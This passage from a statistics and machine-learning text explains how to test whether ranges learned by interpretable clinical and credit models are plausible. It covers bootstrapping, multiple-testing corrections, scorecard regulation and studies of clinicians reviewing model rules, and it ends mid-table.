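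1. Draw 768 women at random from the 768 in the file, putting each one back before the next draw. Some women will appear several times and others not at all. On average, about 486 different women make it into a sample.
2. Refit the model to the new sample with the same algorithm and settings.
3. Centre the new curves on the original 768 women, so that the zero line keeps the same meaning, and read off the endpoint.
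4. Repeat this 10,000 times, or fewer if the model is slow to fit, and sort the endpoints. The middle 95 percent of them form the band.

If the band for the start of the glucose range runs from 119 to 143, it includes the expert's 140, so the excess may be an accident of sampling. A band from 121 to 136 excludes 140, which makes the excess harder to attribute to sampling. Some refits may give no diabetes range, or a range in two pieces. Discarding these refits would make the band misleadingly narrow, so the analyst should report how many there were.

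A range can have a narrow band and still be wrong, because every refit repeats the biases of the same algorithm. A bootstrap could put a narrow band around a false jump like the one Chang and colleagues found at a blood pressure of 225. It also reproduces errors in the file, such as the 11 women recorded with a BMI of 0, since the chance that a new sample contains none of them is about 1 in 65,000. A flag for a forbidden value therefore needs no band, because the value is impossible however consistently the model uses it.

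### Sparse regions

Few patients have extreme values, so the bins at either end of a curve often rest on little evidence. For one bin considered by itself, a rough 95 percent margin on the log-odds is

margin = 1.96 × √(1/women with diabetes + 1/women without)

In a bin where 35 percent of the women have diabetes, about the same as in the whole Pima file, the true contribution is close to zero. The margin shrinks as the bin grows:

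| Women in the bin | With diabetes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | ±0.92 |
| 200 | 70 | ±0.29 |
| 2,000 | 700 | ±0.09 |

Such a bin would show a contribution of +0.3 or more by chance about a quarter of the time with 20 women, and about 2 percent of the time with 200. A model with many small bins will therefore produce many ranges that look odd only by chance. The formula gives only a rough estimate, because additive models share information between bins and adjust for other features.

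Small bins can hide disagreements too. In a bin of 20 women, a true contribution of +0.3 could easily be estimated as negative. When a bin has too few cases, it is better to record "not enough data" than agreement or a flag.

### How many false flags to expect

A model with 20 features, each with a direction test and a threshold test, requires 40 comparisons. Suppose each comparison has a 5 percent chance of raising a flag when the model and the expert agree. If they agree on all 40, the analyst should expect two false flags on average. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 87 percent.

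The proportion of false flags depends on how many real disagreements there are. Suppose the tests detect 80 percent of real disagreements and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other comparisons. With 8 real disagreements among the 40 comparisons, the analyst would expect 6.4 correct flags and 1.6 false ones. With only 2, the expected numbers are 1.6 correct and 1.9 false, so more than half the flags would be wrong.

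The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. To be flagged, each of the 40 comparisons must then have a p-value of at most 0.00125. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the model and the expert agreed. A rough p-value for an endpoint is twice the share of refits that fall on the expert's side. If 60 of the 10,000 refits start the glucose range at 140 or higher, the p-value is 0.012, and the analyst would drop the flag. A thousand refits would be too few for this correction, because even one refit on the expert's side would give a p-value of 0.002, which is above the threshold.

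The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more forgiving, since it limits the expected proportion of false flags instead of the chance of raising any. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its position divided by the number of comparisons, times the proportion of false flags that the analyst will accept. With 40 comparisons and an accepted proportion of 10 percent, the smallest values might look like this:

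| Position | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.0150 |

The analyst finds the last position where the p-value is within its limit and keeps every flag up to there. If all the later p-values also exceed their limits, five flags remain, including the glucose endpoint at 0.012. The Bonferroni correction would have kept two. The guarantee holds when the comparisons are independent and under some kinds of positive dependence, but tests on overlapping features may not meet either condition.

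How strict the correction should be depends on how much work it takes to check a flag. If a clinician can settle one in five minutes, ten false flags waste less than an hour, and a strict correction could hide a range that harms patients. If checking each flag means pulling paper records, the analyst has more reason to wait for strong evidence.

### Ranking the flags

An expert who receives 30 flags in alphabetical order may lose patience before reaching the important ones. A simple way to rank them is to multiply the number of cases affected by the disputed contribution, which is the distance from the model's contribution to the nearest value the expert's statement allows. For a glucose of 128 to 139, the model adds 0.3 and the expert's statement allows at most zero, so the disputed contribution is 0.3.

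The figures below are invented, except for the count of 11 women with a stored BMI of 0. To fill in the last column, the analyst replaces each disputed contribution with the allowed one, runs the model again, and counts the women whose predicted class changes.

| Flag | Women affected | Disputed contribution | Product | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of 55 or over counts against diabetes | 54 | 0.4 | 21.6 | 5 |
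| Glucose of 128 to 139 counts towards diabetes | 60 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 9 |
| BMI of 0 counts towards diabetes | 11 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 4 |
| Risk dips at a glucose of 160 to 179 | 45 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0 |

The age flag ranks first by the product, but correcting the glucose excess would change more predictions. Correcting the dip would change none, because the women it affects are still well above the cut-off for predicting diabetes. A clinic that acts only on the predicted class should rank flags by the number of predictions changed. If its doctors read the probability, even the dip could matter. A contribution of 0.3 raises a probability of 50 percent to 57 percent but a probability of 5 percent only to 6.6 percent, so ranking by change in probability may give another order.

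Neither column ranks the BMI of 0 first, though it should probably be there. It takes minutes to check, and a code for missing values in one feature suggests that others may have the same problem. Products also give a large error for a few people the same weight as a small error for many, and they don't reflect the difference between a missed illness and an unnecessary appointment. The analyst can give gaps extra weight where a missed case does more harm. If clinicians have also ranked groups of patients by risk, the analyst can sort the flags by how far that ranking is from the one in the data.

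### Weight of evidence in credit scorecards

Lenders routinely make a related check when they build a scorecard, a table that gives a loan applicant points for each feature and adds them up. The developer divides a feature such as income into bins and compares past loans that borrowers repaid ("good") with loans on which they defaulted ("bad"). Each bin gets a weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all good loans in the bin / share of all bad loans in the bin)

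A positive value counts towards repayment and a negative one towards default. Take an invented lender with 9,000 good loans and 1,000 bad ones:

| Annual income | Good loans | Bad loans | Share of good | Share of bad | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 20,000 | 1,350 | 300 | 15% | 30% | −0.69 |
| 20,000 to 39,999 | 2,700 | 350 | 30% | 35% | −0.15 |
| 40,000 to 59,999 | 3,150 | 150 | 35% | 15% | +0.85 |
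| 60,000 and over | 1,800 | 200 | 20% | 20% | 0.00 |

A loan officer would expect the values to keep rising with income, because people who earn more should find it easier to repay. The values rise across three bins and then fall by 0.85. The default rate is 4.5 percent for incomes from 40,000 to 59,999 and 10 percent above that. With this many loans, the 95 percent margin on the fall is about ±0.22, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. A lender with 200 loans in the same proportions would have only three bad loans in one of these bins and four in the other. The margin would then be about ±1.55, so the same fall could easily be due to chance.

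Weight of evidence resembles a shape function because it equals the log-odds of repayment in the bin minus the log-odds for all the loans. Its zero line is slightly different, however, because the four values average +0.12 over all 10,000 loans, while an additive model's curve is centred to average 0. Centring the four values the same way moves the top bin from 0 to −0.12, which puts the highest incomes in the learned range for default. Anyone comparing a scorecard with an additive model should use the same zero line for both.

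Developers often repair a broken trend by merging bins. Combining the top two here gives weights that rise steadily, from −0.69 to −0.15 to +0.45. The scorecard looks sensible again but separates good loans from bad ones less well. The information value, a common measure of this separation, falls from 0.28 to 0.20. It is calculated by multiplying each bin's weight of evidence by its share of all good loans minus its share of all bad ones, then adding up the results. Merging also removes the flag before anyone has investigated it. The lender may never have asked the highest earners for proof of income, in which case some of those incomes are false. The developer should keep the original table and record why the trend broke.

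The check also doesn't cover the finished model. Weight of evidence describes one feature at a time in past data, but the scorecard usually multiplies each weight by a coefficient, and the coefficients for all the features are estimated together. If income is strongly correlated with another feature, its coefficient can turn out negative. With a coefficient of −0.2, an income under 20,000 would add 0.14 to an applicant's score, and an income of 40,000 to 59,999 would subtract 0.17. This can happen even if every bin passed the original check, so the direction test needs repeating on the final points.

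### What European law requires

European banks have a legal reason to ask whether a model makes sense. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), covers the models that some banks use to sort borrowers into risk grades, which help determine how much capital the banks must hold. Under Article 174, as it stood in December 2020, the inputs must form a "reasonable and effective basis" for the predictions, and the model must not have material biases. Banks must check that their data are accurate, complete and appropriate, and that the data are representative of their actual borrowers. People must also review the model's results and consider relevant information that the model leaves out.

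Article 179 requires estimates of risk, such as the probability of default, to be "plausible and intuitive" and to rest on the factors that drive the risk. An implausible estimate is therefore a legal problem even if it fits past loans well, but a bank may not base its estimates purely on judgement, even an expert's. The less data the bank has, the more cautious its estimates must be. Neither article gives a numerical test, and "plausible and intuitive" applies to the estimates rather than to each feature's range.

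*Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (Better Regulation, 2017) reproduces guidelines that come closer to a range check. Under these guidelines, banks should assess whether the chosen risk drivers (the features) contribute "in line with their economic meaning". For the invented lender, that would mean explaining why the highest incomes go with more defaults. Banks should also analyse how human judgement affects the model's performance, and should document the experts involved and their reasoning. An expert record with dates, sources and reasons would supply much of this documentation.

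The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) describes machine-learning models as complex techniques that are hard to explain, and it excludes logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, from this category. Staff who validate a machine-learning model should be separate from its developers. They should ask whether its complexity is justified and test how stable the results are under different settings and under the randomness of training. Part of the stability test could be to refit the model and record how far its range endpoints move. The ECB also expects banks to look for unexpected or undesired changes in the logic of models that update themselves, so a bank that uses range checks would need to repeat them after updates.

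The EU AI Act classes software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Providers will have to manage the software's risks, enable human oversight, and use training data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

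### What American guidance recommends

American regulators recommend similar checks but do not require them. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It covers traditional statistical models and AI, but not generative AI, which produces content such as text, or agentic AI, which acts on its own. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

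Two recommendations from the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies fit a range check well. The first is that validators should assess a model's "conceptual soundness", which can include measuring how interpretable it is or comparing it with other models. The second is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who have enough independence and influence to get a model changed. A loan officer who may comment on a strange income range but cannot make anyone investigate it would not meet that description. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the agencies also recommend evaluating that judgement by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes.

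The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the partner agencies. In a bulletin of the same date, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. It also announced that the agencies would ask for information about how banks use AI. Examiners have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026).

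In November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) says the framework adds no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says the April guidance still applies to other models, which would include an ordinary credit scorecard.

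## What studies found when people judged learned ranges

Range checks rely on experts to recognize unreasonable ranges. Several research teams have tested this by showing doctors the rules or curves of a fitted model, and the results depended heavily on what the doctors were asked. When doctors estimated a group's risk without knowing its patients' outcomes, their estimates exposed errors in the data. But doctors hardly agreed with one another when they had to decide whether a curve belonged in a model.

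### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, asked 15 clinicians about the rules of a model that predicts whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-II, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, and covered 24,508 cases from 2001 to 2008, with 17 features such as age, heart rate and a coma score. RuleFit, the method that adds weighted rules into a score, grew many small decision trees and turned their paths into about 2,000 rules. It then fitted the weights with a penalty that sets most of them to zero, leaving 126 rules with three to five features each. On held-back cases, these rules reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on deaths and on survivals) of 74.4 percent, against 67.3 percent for a random forest.

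Clinicians from hospital wards and intensive care in San Francisco each assessed 126 rules, taking 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule. They received 100 dollars each. Assessing all 24,508 patients would not have been feasible for busy doctors.

The screen presented each rule as a description of a group of patients. For the condition "age at most 73.65", it showed "56.17 (16.01–73.65)", which gave the median age of the matching patients and the ages of the youngest and oldest. The same figures for the whole sample appeared underneath. The clinician then rated how belonging to the group changes a patient's risk of death, choosing one of five answers from "highly decrease" through "no effect" to "highly increase". The screen did not show how many of the group had died.

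This format also usefully shows the lowest or highest value in the file, because it puts that value in place of a rule's open end. Some of the ranges that Gennatas and colleagues print start at a heart rate of 0. In intensive care, a 0 could mean a cardiac arrest or a missing measurement, but the five-point risk scale gave clinicians no way to ask which.

To find disagreements, the researchers ranked the rules twice from lowest to highest risk, once by the share of matching patients who died and once by the clinicians' average answer:

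rank difference = rank by deaths − rank by clinicians' answers

A negative difference means that the clinicians thought the group more at risk, relative to the other groups, than the deaths suggest. The preprint's methods section subtracts the other way round, but its table of results follows the definition given here. An invented example with five groups shows how the measure works:

| Group | Deaths | Rank by deaths | Average answer (1 to 5) | Rank by answers | Rank difference |
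|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and alert | 2% | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Over 80, otherwise stable | 8% | 2 | 3.9 | 4 | −2 |
| Fast pulse | 11% | 3 | 3.2 | 2 | +1 |
| High blood urea | 17% | 4 | 3.4 | 3 | +1 |
| Unresponsive | 28% | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 0 |

Rank differences always add up to zero, so overrating one group makes others look underrated. The clinicians in the example put fast pulse and high urea in the right order, but both groups get +1 because the clinicians ranked patients over 80 above them. Among 126 rules, one misplaced rule shifts each of the others by at most one place, so the problem is small. Rank differences also don't show errors that affect all groups equally. If clinicians believed every group's risk of death was twice its true value, all the rank differences would be 0.

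The clinicians' ranking of the rules contained real knowledge. When Gennatas and colleagues used it to sort the rules into five equal groups, average mortality rose with each group.

### What the largest disagreements turned out to mean

Gennatas and colleagues examined 12 rules, the 5 percent with the most negative rank differences and the 5 percent with the most positive. This method always flags about a dozen rules, even when the clinicians and the data agree closely, but these differences were large. The clinicians had ranked some groups more than 40 positions too high or 35 too low, compared with the ranking based on deaths.

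| Patients described | Rules | Clinicians' ranking compared with deaths | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced coma score and slower pulse | 3 | too high | not established |
| Old age with few other problems | 2 | too high | clinicians overrated age |
| Lowest coma scores | 1 | too high | miscoded coma scores |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | 4 | too low | clinicians underrated these features |
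| High blood-oxygen ratio | 2 | too low | missing values filled in with the average |

The rule about the lowest coma scores led to the most striking discovery. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates how well a patient responds, and a low score normally means a gravely ill person. The clinicians placed this group 43 positions higher than the deaths did. The reason was that staff cannot assess the responses of a patient with a breathing tube, and MIMIC-II had given all such patients the lowest possible score. The team that maintains the data confirmed this. Gennatas and colleagues then used a later release, MIMIC-III, to find out who had been on a tube:

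| Patients | Number | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score below 8, no breathing tube | 1,236 | 28% |
| Breathing tube | 6,493 | 19% |

Pooling the two groups gives a mortality of about 20 percent, because the patients with tubes outnumber the others by five to one. A model given only the coma score therefore learns a risk that is much too low for patients who are truly unresponsive. According to Gennatas and colleagues, the literature had largely ignored the miscoding, although Google Scholar listed over ten thousand citations of the MIMIC data by December 2018. The three rules about a reduced coma score and a slower pulse also cover patients with very low scores, so the same error may have affected those rules.

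In six of the 12 cases, Gennatas and colleagues concluded that the clinicians were mistaken. Patients over about 74 whose other measurements were reassuring died less often than the clinicians expected. Patients with high blood urea or bilirubin, two waste products that build up when the kidneys or liver fail, died more often than expected, as earlier research would have predicted. Data problems accounted for only three of the 12 cases, so an analyst who changed the model to match the clinicians wherever they disagreed would often have made it worse. The conclusion about age is less secure than the one about urea because the data come from one intensive care unit, where doctors may have admitted only the fitter old patients.

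### Removing the disputed rules

The next experiment tested whether the model improved without the disputed rules. Gennatas and colleagues grouped the rules by the size of the rank difference, ignoring its sign, and removed one group after another, starting with the most disputed. They trained each version on 70 percent of the MIMIC-II cases and measured its AUC on three sets of test cases:

| Test cases | Effect of removing the most disputed rules |
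|---|---|
| The other 30 percent of MIMIC-II | worse |
| The MIMIC-II patients, with features recoded for MIMIC-III | better |
| New patients treated from 2008 to 2012 | better |

A developer who tested only on MIMIC-II would have concluded that the clinicians' answers were worthless. The disputed rules helped there because the test cases contained the same errors as the training cases. Those rules lowered performance once the database's maintainers had recoded the features or the hospital had changed its record-keeping software in 2008. Removing all but the 53 least disputed rules also lowered performance, probably because the model had become too simple.

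The clinicians' answers also reduced the number of cases needed for training. With only the less disputed rules, performance on the recoded data levelled off at about 400 training cases, compared with about 800 with all 126 rules. The smaller set of rules still performed significantly better with 6,400 training cases. The advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested on MIMIC-III.

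RuleFit had already found the 126 rules in a much larger set of cases, so 400 cases were enough to set the rules' weights but not to discover the rules. A small hospital with only 400 records could not have done this with its own data alone. Gennatas and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how many rules to remove takes a separate set of cases, ideally from another institution, but all their data came from one hospital. Shrinking the weights of disputed rules instead of deleting the rules gave similar results.

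Later projects have applied the design to other outcomes but have not repeated the transfer test. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* uses it to predict which children in intensive care are ready to breathe without a tube. The researchers divided each rank difference by the standard deviation of the experts' answers, so that a disagreement with the data counts for more when the experts agree with each other. A rank difference of 40 becomes 80 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but stays at 40 if it is 1.0.

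*Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a warning system based on four vital signs. A random forest produced 3,198 rules, and an automatic filter cut them to 389 before experts helped select the final ones. At 20 seconds per rule, one clinician would need more than two hours to review 389 rules and almost 18 hours to review all 3,198. Some filtering is therefore unavoidable, but as with RuleMatrix, it can keep experts from seeing a rule with an impossible value.

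### Whether doctors can read a curve

Shape functions are harder to present than rules, because a doctor has to interpret a graph. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 12 doctors from the anaesthesiology and intensive care department of a university hospital in Münster, Germany. The model used the first 48 hours of intensive care measurements in MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. The doctors watched a ten-minute video and then worked through eight of the model's functions, four single-feature curves and four pair terms. The researchers had chosen half of the functions because they fitted medical knowledge and half because they contradicted it.

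For each function, the doctors first read off a risk for a given value and a value for a given risk. They got 91 percent of these 192 answers right. They then judged statements about the function as a whole, for example that a breathing rate of 35 per minute carries a lower risk than one of 30. They got 83 percent of these 360 answers right. Guessing would get half right, so people who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score the same.

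The doctors' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Their median answer was that they were "certain" they understood a function. The four doctors with a scientific background were the most confident group, but they got 82 percent of the statements right, compared with 89 percent for the four medical specialists. Groups of four are too small for a firm comparison, but an analyst would do well to include a few test questions in a review rather than rely on the expert's confidence.

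The doctors also had to say whether they would include each function in the model, and they agreed about as much as they would have by chance. Hegselmann and colleagues reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 (95 percent interval −0.07 to 0.10), where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means chance agreement. Alpha would have been 1 if all the doctors had rejected the four functions that contradicted medical knowledge and accepted the other four.

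Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement and think the doctors applied different standards. Some accepted many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others accepted only functions that matched their own knowledge. The question "Would you include this?" combines a medical question with one about how much error is tolerable. An analyst can separate the two by asking experts only for the expected range and setting the tolerance in advance.

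The doctors' comments suggest how to draw better graphs. Seven complained about pair terms with weak effects and no clear borders, and seven about curves that jumped up and down with small changes in the feature. Five mentioned bins too narrow to see, and another five mentioned odd behaviour at very high or low values. The doctors found straight-line relationships easy to understand. The researchers recommend using fewer bins than their software's default of 256 and agreeing with clinicians beforehand on the limits for valid measurements.

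Before the review, the researchers made the doctors' task easier in two ways. They removed the most obvious errors by deleting 157 implausible measurements and giving unknown values their own bin. They also kept the model small. The doctors' version, with 34 features and 34 pair terms, had an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.872 for a version with 714 features. Making a model small enough to review tends to reduce its performance, although the loss was small here.

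### Reviewing a whole model

In 2022 researchers at the same hospital reported a review of a complete model. The model predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The researchers used 15,589 intensive care stays from 2006 to 2019, of which 5.7 percent were followed by one of these outcomes. From 169 variables they derived 1,423 features, such as the lowest heart rate in the last four hours. They fitted an EBM, the additive model with stepped curves, and kept its 80 most useful curves and five pair terms. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then examined all 85 functions together in four hours, about three minutes per function.

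The team had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem. A function could have more than one:

| Problem | Functions affected | Removals for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unequal care for different groups | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the data arose, not the patients' condition | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has an effect that nobody can interpret | 17 | 10 |

Thirty-three functions had at least one problem. The team removed 18 and kept 15, because it had decided to remove a function only if the problem was clear and affected many patients. It often kept functions that contradicted medical knowledge. The team most often removed a function because the reviewers could not tell what it meant, which is not evidence that the function was wrong.

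Five of the removed curves concerned partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The team noticed from the graphs' histograms of patient values that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, so ranges learned from older measurements no longer applied. Without the histograms, a clinician might have found the curves reasonable. The team also removed all five pair terms as impossible to interpret, since doctors rarely think about such combinations of features.

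The researchers measured the effect on accuracy using the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes better. Random guessing would score about 0.06 on the second measure.

| Model | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| 80 curves and 5 pair terms (the model reviewed) | 0.646 | 0.113 |
| 67 curves left after the review | 0.680 | 0.119 |

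The AUC rose from 0.646 before the review to 0.680 after it. Dropping the pair terms explains the whole gain, since the model with 80 curves and no pair terms already had an AUC of 0.681. An ordinary comparison of the models with and without pair terms would have justified dropping them, without any doctors. Removing the other 13 curves made no clear difference in either direction, given standard deviations of about 0.02. The researchers took the gain as a sign that the model would generalize better, but the table supports a more modest claim, that the hospital could discard the curves its doctors distrusted with little or no loss of accuracy.

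The researchers also tried the approach on MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the Boston data, where the model reached an AUC of 0.760. But they fitted new curves to those data, so the result does not show that the ranges approved in Münster hold in Boston.

The reviewers said they found it hard to consider one feature at a time, because in practice a doctor combines many measurements with the patient's history. They also had trouble judging values outside the usual range and derived features such as trends. They noticed that they tended to invent explanations for a curve without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when a curve was hard to interpret, which is when an independent opinion would be most useful. These tendencies are another reason to close the expert's record before showing the curve.

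The three reviewers decided together, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed if they had worked separately. The researchers expect that other reviewers would have removed different curves.

### Why longer rules can seem more plausible

People may also prefer a rule for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected 2,958 judgements from 390 non-expert online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, paying seven cents per judgement. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that people could understand but not judge reliably: poisonous mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and film ratings.

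In the first experiment, workers saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases about equally well. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores. The workers stated which rule seemed more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The table gives the correlation between rule length and preference (Kendall's tau, from −1 to 1). A positive value means that workers preferred longer rules. The last column comes from a second experiment with different workers.

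| Subject | Correlation | Correlation after testing workers on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | not reported |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | not reported |

Workers did not clearly prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects, partly because "and" is ambiguous. "He invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both, but in a rule every condition must hold. For the second experiment, the researchers added test questions in which one rule contained conditions that could not all be true. The share of workers who failed the entry quiz rose from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms.

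An expert could make the same mistake with "glucose of at least 126 and BMI of at least 30" by taking it to include everyone with high glucose and everyone with a high BMI. Describing the matching patients, as Gennatas and colleagues did, and giving the number who meet all the conditions both make this less likely.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. When asked which was more probable, 85 percent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The first option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

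The comparison with rules is imperfect because the extra detail about Linda is part of the conclusion and can only make it less likely, while extra conditions in the "if" part of a rule can make its conclusion more likely. For example, diabetes may well be more likely given high glucose and a high BMI than given high glucose alone. Preferring a longer rule is therefore not always a fallacy, but the workers had little reason to prefer one here, since the researchers had matched the rules for accuracy.

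People may also have good reasons for wanting more conditions. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that "has a trunk" is enough to distinguish elephants from other animals but does little to describe them. They cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that weighed all the features. A short rule may likewise lack a range that experts expect because the algorithm could separate the classes without it.

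### Small samples and one convincing condition

In a third experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told workers how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. Workers preferred rules with a higher success rate (a correlation of 0.24) but paid no detectable attention to the number of films. One pair shows why the number matters:

| Rule for a badly rated film | Films covered | Correct | 95 percent margin |
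|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 995 | 52% | ±3 points |
| In English and released in 2010 | 55 | 53% | ±13 points |

The longer rule's one-point advantage is meaningless with such a wide margin of error. Extra conditions usually leave fewer cases, so longer rules often look more accurate by chance. An analyst who shows experts a death rate of 30 percent should therefore include a range such as "10 to 50 percent", because they may overlook a bare count of 20 patients.

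Single conditions also influenced people's judgments. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other workers rate how relevant each feature or condition seemed. For mushrooms, workers tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant feature scored higher (a correlation of 0.27), while the average relevance of a rule's features had a weak negative correlation with preference (−0.11). One convincing feature may therefore be enough to make people accept a rule, and a longer rule has more chances to contain one. A doctor might accept a rule with an odd range for skinfold thickness because it also requires a glucose above 180. Asking about each condition separately would reveal the odd range.

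One of the researchers had earlier found that people trust a rule more if its conditions belong together. People readily accepted that a city offers a high quality of life if it has many book publishers and has been a European Capital of Culture. They were more doubtful when the second condition was instead the number of airlines founded there. The researchers found no significant correlation between people's preference for a rule and the familiarity of its items, which they measured using links between Wikipedia articles. They had suspected that people prefer rules with familiar items.

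It is uncertain how much of this applies to experts, who know more about the subject and have more than seven cents at stake. In other research, trained people have also neglected sample size and committed the conjunction fallacy, so expertise does not fully protect against these errors.

### Smaller reviews by experts

Many projects include a brief expert review of learned rules, often by a few doctors. For *CRTRE* (2024), nine doctors from cardiology, neurosurgery and ear, nose and throat medicine rated whether each rule "contains causality", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). One rule that scored 4 predicted heart disease from five conditions, including middle age, an abnormal heart tracing and normal blood pressure. Normal blood pressure does not cause heart disease, so the doctors were probably responding to the other conditions, but a single score for the whole rule cannot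 show this. The scale also had no "no opinion" option, and the doctors saw the predicted disease along with the conditions, which encourages them to look for reasons why the rule might be true.

An expert's objection to a rule is often more informative than a score. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts examined seven rules that together covered 56 of 166 flagged entries in the data. They considered six of the rules reasonable and useful, but called some of the seven, including two of those six, slightly too general. This suggests that a learned range is too wide, because the rule applies to patients whom the experts would leave out. The next step would be to ask where the range should end.

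Reviews that combine several aims are harder to interpret. For *A Hybrid Model for 30-Day Syncope Prognosis Prediction in the Emergency Department*, two specialists in fainting reviewed rules with up to three conditions. They removed those without a clear clinical meaning, graded the others by how much they change the risk, and selected 20 to keep the model simple. The number selected therefore does not measure how many of the original rules were plausible.

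In some recent reviews, doctors judged explanations instead of ranges. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated the output of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. Their average ratings for seven statements ran from 3.60 to 4.60. The highest average had a standard deviation of 0.55, which is consistent with three ratings of 5 and two of 4. If one clinician had given a 3 instead of a 5, that average would have fallen to 4.20. The researchers warn against treating these ratings as proof of clinical benefit. The clinicians agreed that BMI and a long-term measure of blood sugar were important, but a model can rely on an important feature and still have learned the wrong range for it.

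## Why a model learns an implausible range

When the San Francisco clinicians disagreed with a rule about intensive care patients, sometimes a record was faulty and sometimes the clinician was wrong. An analyst cannot tell which from the flag alone, but the likely causes show up differently in the data, so a few checks can usually narrow them down.

| Cause | How the range arises | What to check |
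|---|---|---|
| Filled-in values | One number stands for many patients whom nobody measured | Does the odd range lie at the fill value, and does it vanish when missing values get their own code? |
| Unrecorded variable | The feature reveals something the file leaves out, such as a breathing tube | Does the range persist among patients who are alike in that respect? |
| Treatment | Care lowers the risk of the patients who most need it | Does use of the treatment rise where the risk falls? |
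| Target leakage | The outcome, or its diagnosis, changed the feature | Which came first? |
| Sparse data | A few unusual patients shape the curve | How many cases are there, and does the range survive refitting? |
| A real pattern | The expert had a different comparison in mind | Does the expert still object when asked about the same patients? |

Coding errors, such as the Pima zeros and the miscoded coma score, resemble filled-in values because in both cases a number stands for something other than a measurement. Correlated features can also produce odd ranges, but those ranges tend to move or disappear when the analyst refits the model.

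### A blood-oxygen ratio that revealed breathing tubes

Two of the disputed rules covered patients with a high P/F ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A higher ratio means the lungs are working better, so the clinicians expected fewer deaths among these patients than the data showed.

In MIMIC-II, 54 percent of patients had no recorded ratio, and filling the gaps with the mean placed all of them at 332.60. The disputed rules began at 336.67 and 342.31. Every patient with a filled-in value therefore fell just below both rules, and everyone inside them had a measured ratio. Staff mostly took that measurement from sicker patients. Gennatas and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the patients with a measured ratio had a breathing tube, compared with about 6 percent of those without one. They then compared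 mortality among patients with a ratio above 336.67:

| Ratio above 336.67 | Share who died |
|---|---|
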